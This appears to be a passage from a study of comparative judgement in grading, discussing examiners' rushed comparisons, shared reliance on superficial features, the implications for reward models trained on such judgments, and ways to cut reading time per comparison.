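Two of the climate law examiners had median times of only 18–24 seconds per comparison, which is far too short to read two papers, although an examiner saw each paper about three times on average and may have remembered some of them. Some examiners admitted reading only parts of papers. Reviews of papers whose new grades differed from the original ones suggested that the comparisons favoured clear structure and readable prose over legal reasoning. A high SSR does not rule this out, because judges can agree by relying on the same superficial features. A reward model trained on such answers would learn to reward those features.

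For long texts, reading may take more time than deciding. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite a study in which five teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short science answers and 3 hours to mark them. Whitehouse and Pollitt's software reduced the reading by keeping one essay from each pair for the next comparison, so the judge read only one new essay each time. If reading takes most of the time, this could nearly double the number of comparisons per hour, a much larger gain than the 20% from pairing essays 1.5 apart. But a judge who misreads an essay may make the same mistake in two comparisons, so the errors in those comparisons would no longer be independent.
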